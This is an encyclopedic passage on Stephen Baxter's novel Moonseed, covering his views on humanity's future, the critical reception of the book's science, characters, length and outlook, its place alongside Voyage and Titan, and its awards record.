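Baxter's own worries about the future were more familiar than the disaster in *Moonseed*. In a 1999 interview, he said the next century was "probably the bottleneck", and pointed to population, food production and water use, all of which he thought were heading the wrong way. He feared nuclear war less than he had as a boy. He was using "bottleneck" loosely. In biology, it means a period when a population shrinks so far that only a few individuals leave descendants, which is close to what happens to humanity in *Moonseed*.

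Baxter favours cooperation over people looking after only themselves. A 2013 blog review quotes an exchange in which a woman takes offence when a man asks whether she is a survivalist. "We got where we are by cooperating, by helping each other," she answers, and adds that people will have to be smart to survive. The reviewer thinks this roughly sums up what Baxter attempts in many of his novels.

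Baxter argued for settling the Moon partly because people already knew how to get there and could by then do it fairly cheaply. A Moon base would not have done much about food or water shortages on Earth, though, and it could protect humanity from the loss of the Earth only once it no longer needed supplies. Since that would take a long time, it mattered that the Moon, unlike Mars, is only three days away and, as Baxter put it, "doesn't wander around the sky relative to Earth". A struggling colony could always hope for help from home, though Henry's settlers have to manage without it.

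## How reviewers received the book

Gary K. Wolfe, who noticed how conveniently slow the Moonseed is, enjoyed the novel. He reviewed it in August 1998, the month of its British publication, and Locus' *Profiles of Recent Books* (1998) quotes him as calling it "a profoundly silly book" on "a number of levels". He compared it to the work of Irwin Allen, the producer of *The Towering Inferno* and other disaster films of the 1970s. He said Baxter had added the narrative tricks of James Michener, whose huge historical novels can begin with the formation of the land, and the sensibility of the Apollo 11 astronaut Buzz Aldrin. But Wolfe ended up calling the book a terrific sideshow of an apocalypse, with "lots of lava", and he thought Baxter was such a passionate and ingenuous storyteller "that he finally sells you".

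The Kirkus Reviews reviewer was less enthusiastic in September, liking the spaceflight but complaining that padding "slows the pace to a crawl". Author Wars lists three more magazine reviews from 1999, by Mark Tiedemann in *Science Fiction Age* (January), Joe Sanders in *The New York Review of Science Fiction* (March) and Peter Heck in *Asimov's Science Fiction* (May).

Four other people wrote undated reviews of the first editions: Steven H Silver, David Langford, Paul Hughes and the Canadian reviewer Christian Sauvé, who wrote the web page *Moonseed, Stephen Baxter*. Silver calls *Titan* Baxter's last novel and Langford writes of "now Moonseed", so at least those two reviews must have been written close to publication. The rest of the criticism dates from 2003 or later, and some of it is by people returning to the book after ten or twenty years.

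### The threat and the science

Kirkus Reviews called the threat "intriguing and original", but also "unconvincingly developed". It gave no reasons for the criticism, but its reviewer could describe the Moonseed's nature only through two questions, which may explain the complaint. The publisher's page for Baxter's e-book quotes only the praise.

Sauvé found *Moonseed* far more original than the usual catastrophe story, and better built and cleverer than its Hollywood equivalents. He argued partly from money, since a film studio has to pay for every collapsing building, while destroying the Earth costs a novelist no more than a conversation between two minor characters. He picked out the destruction of Edinburgh and the wave that erases Seattle, "backed by I-guess-accurate physics".

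He also traced the plot to *When Worlds Collide*, a 1933 novel by Philip Wylie and Edwin Balmer in which a stray planet destroys the Earth and a few people escape by rocket to that planet's companion. Simon Bradshaw, writing in Vector in 2011, cites the same book as one example of "a well-worn plot template". So the originality that Sauvé and Kirkus admired is mostly in the dust rather than the plot.

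Early reviewers mostly trusted the science. Hughes thought it kept an over-the-top story grounded, and Langford found Baxter convincing on how to make space travel cheaper. The e-book page quotes *New Scientist*, "Science fiction in which the science is right", but the quote doesn't name the novel and may come from a review of another Baxter book.

Later readers disagreed about the geology. ImperialViolet's *Book Review* (2003) welcomes it, because the blogger had expected physics from a hard science fiction writer and had never read a novel whose science was mainly geology. A reader on Hardcover accepted that a story about something that eats bedrock needs some geology, but was bored by the descriptions of the rocks around Edinburgh. The subject evidently interested Baxter, who in 2003 published a book about James Hutton, the eighteenth-century Edinburgh geologist who found some of his evidence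 for the Earth's great age on the slopes of Arthur's Seat.

John Walker, the programmer behind Fourmilab, was the most critical of the science, but he was always eager to pick the book up again. In 2013 he wrote that it contained "goofs and quibbles big enough to run a dinosaur-killer impactor through". He gave one example, "harenodynamics", and said readers would know what he meant when they got there. The rocket engineer Krafft Ehricke used the word, which comes from the Latin for sand, in the 1980s when he proposed that spacecraft might land on the Moon by skidding along the surface, with the lunar soil as a brake. If Baxter borrowed that idea, Walker's reaction is easy to understand, because a craft coming down from a low lunar orbit is moving at about 1.7 kilometres a second and would need a very long runway without any boulders.

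Another blogger, in *Stephen Baxter Moonseed (1998)*, also from 2013, suspected that Baxter was stretching quantum theory but thought the amount of engrossing science made a "genially preposterous conclusion" almost believable. The reader on Hardcover objected to the aliens. This reader understood the Moonseed as something aliens had left behind to build a solar sail, a huge thin mirror that sunlight pushes through space, and thought one invented substance was enough for a story about real science. Other reviewers treat the spaceship idea as only Henry's theory. The objection is reasonable either way, because the dust would be just as dangerous to the people in Edinburgh if nobody had made it.

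### The characters

Silver found the characters likeable and believable individually, but complained that they never seem to connect with anyone. For example, he did not find Henry's divorce from Geena, Henry's new relationship with Jane, or Jane's family particularly convincing.

Sauvé objected to the number of characters. He named three whom Baxter barely introduces before forgetting them, and others the book could do without, including Henry's colleague Blue Ishiguro. He would also have cut Infinite Egress, a doomsday cult whose members drum and chant as the pools of dust spread through Edinburgh. He considered the cult a cliché, but Silver wanted Baxter to explore it at greater length. Sauvé also made fun of the soap-opera complications that keep the main characters together, and asked whether it was possible to pick a worse crew for the Moon.

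Sauvé then decided that this didn't really matter in a disaster story. "Who cares about individual humans when the whole race is at risk?" he asked. This is a fair defence of the minor characters. The catastrophe moves from Scotland to Seattle, so the novel needs witnesses in each place, and most of them die too soon to be developed. The defence works less well for Henry, Geena and Arkady, because they spend the long flight to the Moon alone together in a small capsule.

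Later readers were no kinder. The 2013 blogger thought the dialogue belonged in a prime-time television detective drama and compared the cast to Fisher-Price toys, each defined by an occupation, "the doctor, the butcher, the policeman". Mark Yon, rereading the novel for SFFWorld in 2019, called the characters "fairly nondescript" but liked the breadth of the story. The reader on Hardcover found Henry whiny, especially about how backward everything in Britain was, and felt that some of the other characters existed only to describe a disaster and then die in it. Hughes credited the book with "good characters" but named none in his two-paragraph review.

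The 2013 blogger mentions a Goodreads reader who wondered whether *Moonseed* was an early novel, written before Baxter had learned to write people, but it was his ninth novel for adults. SF Encyclopedia finds a similar weakness in *Anti-Ice* (1993), where the tone can turn flat, almost metallic, when the focus is on individual people. It finds a milder form in *The Time Ships* (1995), though it considers that book his finest single early work. Baxter's trouble with people was therefore not new, and it had not kept him from writing a much-admired book. But characters matter more in a disaster novel about families losing their homes than in *The Time Ships*, a sequel to H. G. Wells's *The Time Machine* that ranges over vast stretches of time.

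### The length

The first editions ran to more than 530 pages, and Kirkus blamed "too many minor characters and unnecessary scenes" for the slow pace. Silver thought Baxter's ideas could sustain a novel of that length. He found *Moonseed* slightly faster than *Titan*, but thought it had long stretches in which little happens and much detail that doesn't advance the plot. Sauvé considered the length a strength for the richness it allows.

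Those who wanted a shorter book don't agree on what to cut. The 2013 blogger found the middle weak but thought the last couple of hundred pages made up for it. Sauvé also thought the story gathered speed towards the end, and that its "wide-open conclusion" rewarded the reader. The reviewer at SF Reviews, who first read the book in 2000 and went back to it in January 2010, thought the end was the problem. He thought a perfectly acceptable thriller turns into a nostalgic look back at passing time, either because Baxter is obsessed with the past or because he can't wind up a plot. On the second reading he lost interest and stopped 20 pages from the end of a 662-page edition. He praised the writing and the imagination but gave the book two out of five.

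Baxter follows the survivors into the future in those last pages. What a reader thinks of the length therefore depends partly on whether they are reading for the disaster, which has reached its climax by then, or to find out what becomes of humanity.

### Gloom and comfort

*Titan* had given Baxter a reputation for misery. Bradshaw recalls the hostility it met and quotes an online reviewer who wrote in December 1998 that "It would not surprise me if reading that book caused birth defects". Bradshaw suspects much of the hostility was a reaction to Baxter's bitterness about what politicians had done to NASA, and to the ordeals Baxter puts his astronauts through.

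Silver thought it odd that *Moonseed*, a disaster novel, avoids the pessimism of *Titan*. He described its outlook as a strange mixture of Luddite and technological philosophy, in which technology has caused many of our problems and the right response is more technology. He suggested that this might be why the novel works as well as it does.

Yon reached a similar conclusion two decades later. He thought the ending's main point was that people facing extreme challenges will adapt, collaborate and survive. From the viewpoint of 2019 he found this "a very positive and comforting thought", though he added that nobody could say how true it was.

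The 2013 blogger, however, complained of Baxter's "characteristically overwhelming pessimism", citing environmental collapse, widespread cancer, dead babies and extinction, among other things. The reader on Hardcover began to expect every main character to die, and felt the book lacked the small element of hope that a story about huge natural disasters needs. That reader blamed Baxter's decision to hide Henry's plan, and this seems right. If readers knew earlier that Henry hoped to make the Moon habitable, they would have something to hope for while Scotland burned.

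In a 1999 interview on Baxter's official website, Tanya Brown asked him why his recent books had become more pessimistic. He wasn't sure they had, since humanity also loses in the earlier Xeelee books, and said that optimism and pessimism are "a question of timescale". Predicting that mankind will be extinct in five years is surely pessimistic, he argued, but predicting that it will last five million years sounds optimistic until one remembers that the universe will last trillions of times longer. He also admitted to "a huge stab of pessimism" on turning forty. He turned forty in November 1997, nine months before *Moonseed* came out, so he had probably written most of the book by then.

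The remark about timescale explains much of the disagreement. In *Moonseed* nearly everybody dies within a few years, but over centuries the species survives the loss of its planet, and Yon takes comfort from the part of the book that takes this longer view. The longer view is less of an answer to the blogger, who accepted that Baxter was offering hope through "unflinching realism and scientific endeavour" but complained about having to read hundreds of pages of death to get to it. Baxter told Brown that he had come through his own low period by reflecting that there are more important things than an individual, and Sauvé read the novel in the same spirit. Readers who want to care about Jane or Henry for their own sakes are likely to find it bleaker.

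### Its place in the trilogy

Walker thought *Voyage* and *Titan* were better overall, without saying why, but added that anyone who had enjoyed them would almost certainly like *Moonseed*. SF Encyclopedia calls the novel "a not entirely successful attempt" to combine Baxter's usual concerns with the American style of disaster story.

Several reviewers singled out the Moon flight, which is the novel's closest link to the other two books. Kirkus wrote that Baxter "revels in the gritty, practical details" of spaceflight and moon-walking. Wolfe thought that saving the Earth interested Baxter less than how people would mount a new Moon landing if they had to do it immediately with existing technology.

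Bradshaw took this further. The mission to Mars in *Voyage* is a triumph, but NASA has sacrificed its probes to the outer planets to pay for it and afterwards has nowhere to go. In *Titan* the agency is dying, and its last great effort becomes a bitter parody of Apollo. In *Moonseed* Henry doesn't even want to be an astronaut, and the voyage is an ordeal he endures on the way to something else. Bradshaw argued that Baxter's real admiration is for engineers solving problems under pressure, whatever the goal, and that he distils it further with each book, until the Moon flight becomes "the epitome of what NASA's culture can achieve". Bradshaw had written two stories with Baxter about an imaginary British space programme, and acknowledged that he was not a detached critic. His argument concerns only one episode of the novel, so it is compatible with Walker's preference for the other two books.

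### Awards

*Moonseed* won no awards. According to the Science Fiction Awards Database's *Stephen Baxter*, his earlier novels *Voyage* and *Titan* were both shortlisted for the Arthur C. Clarke Award, a juried prize for a science fiction novel published in Britain, and *Voyage* won the Sidewise Award for alternate history. *Moonseed* is not on the shortlist in Dreaming About Other Worlds' *1999 Clarke Award Nominees* (2008). Tricia Sullivan's *Dreaming in Smoke* won that year.

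*Moonseed*'s only placing was in the annual poll of *Locus* readers, where it came 14th among the science fiction novels of 1998. *Titan* had come ninth in its year and *Voyage* eleventh. The Science Fiction Awards Database's *Locus Awards 1999* lists it above two novels from the Clarke shortlist, John Barnes's *Earth Made of Glass* (22nd) and Ken MacLeod's *The Cassini Division* (29th), although MacLeod's book had no American edition until 1999. Readers ranked two of Baxter's 1998 short stories much higher in their category, placing "Moon-Calf" fourth and "Dante Dreams" fifth.
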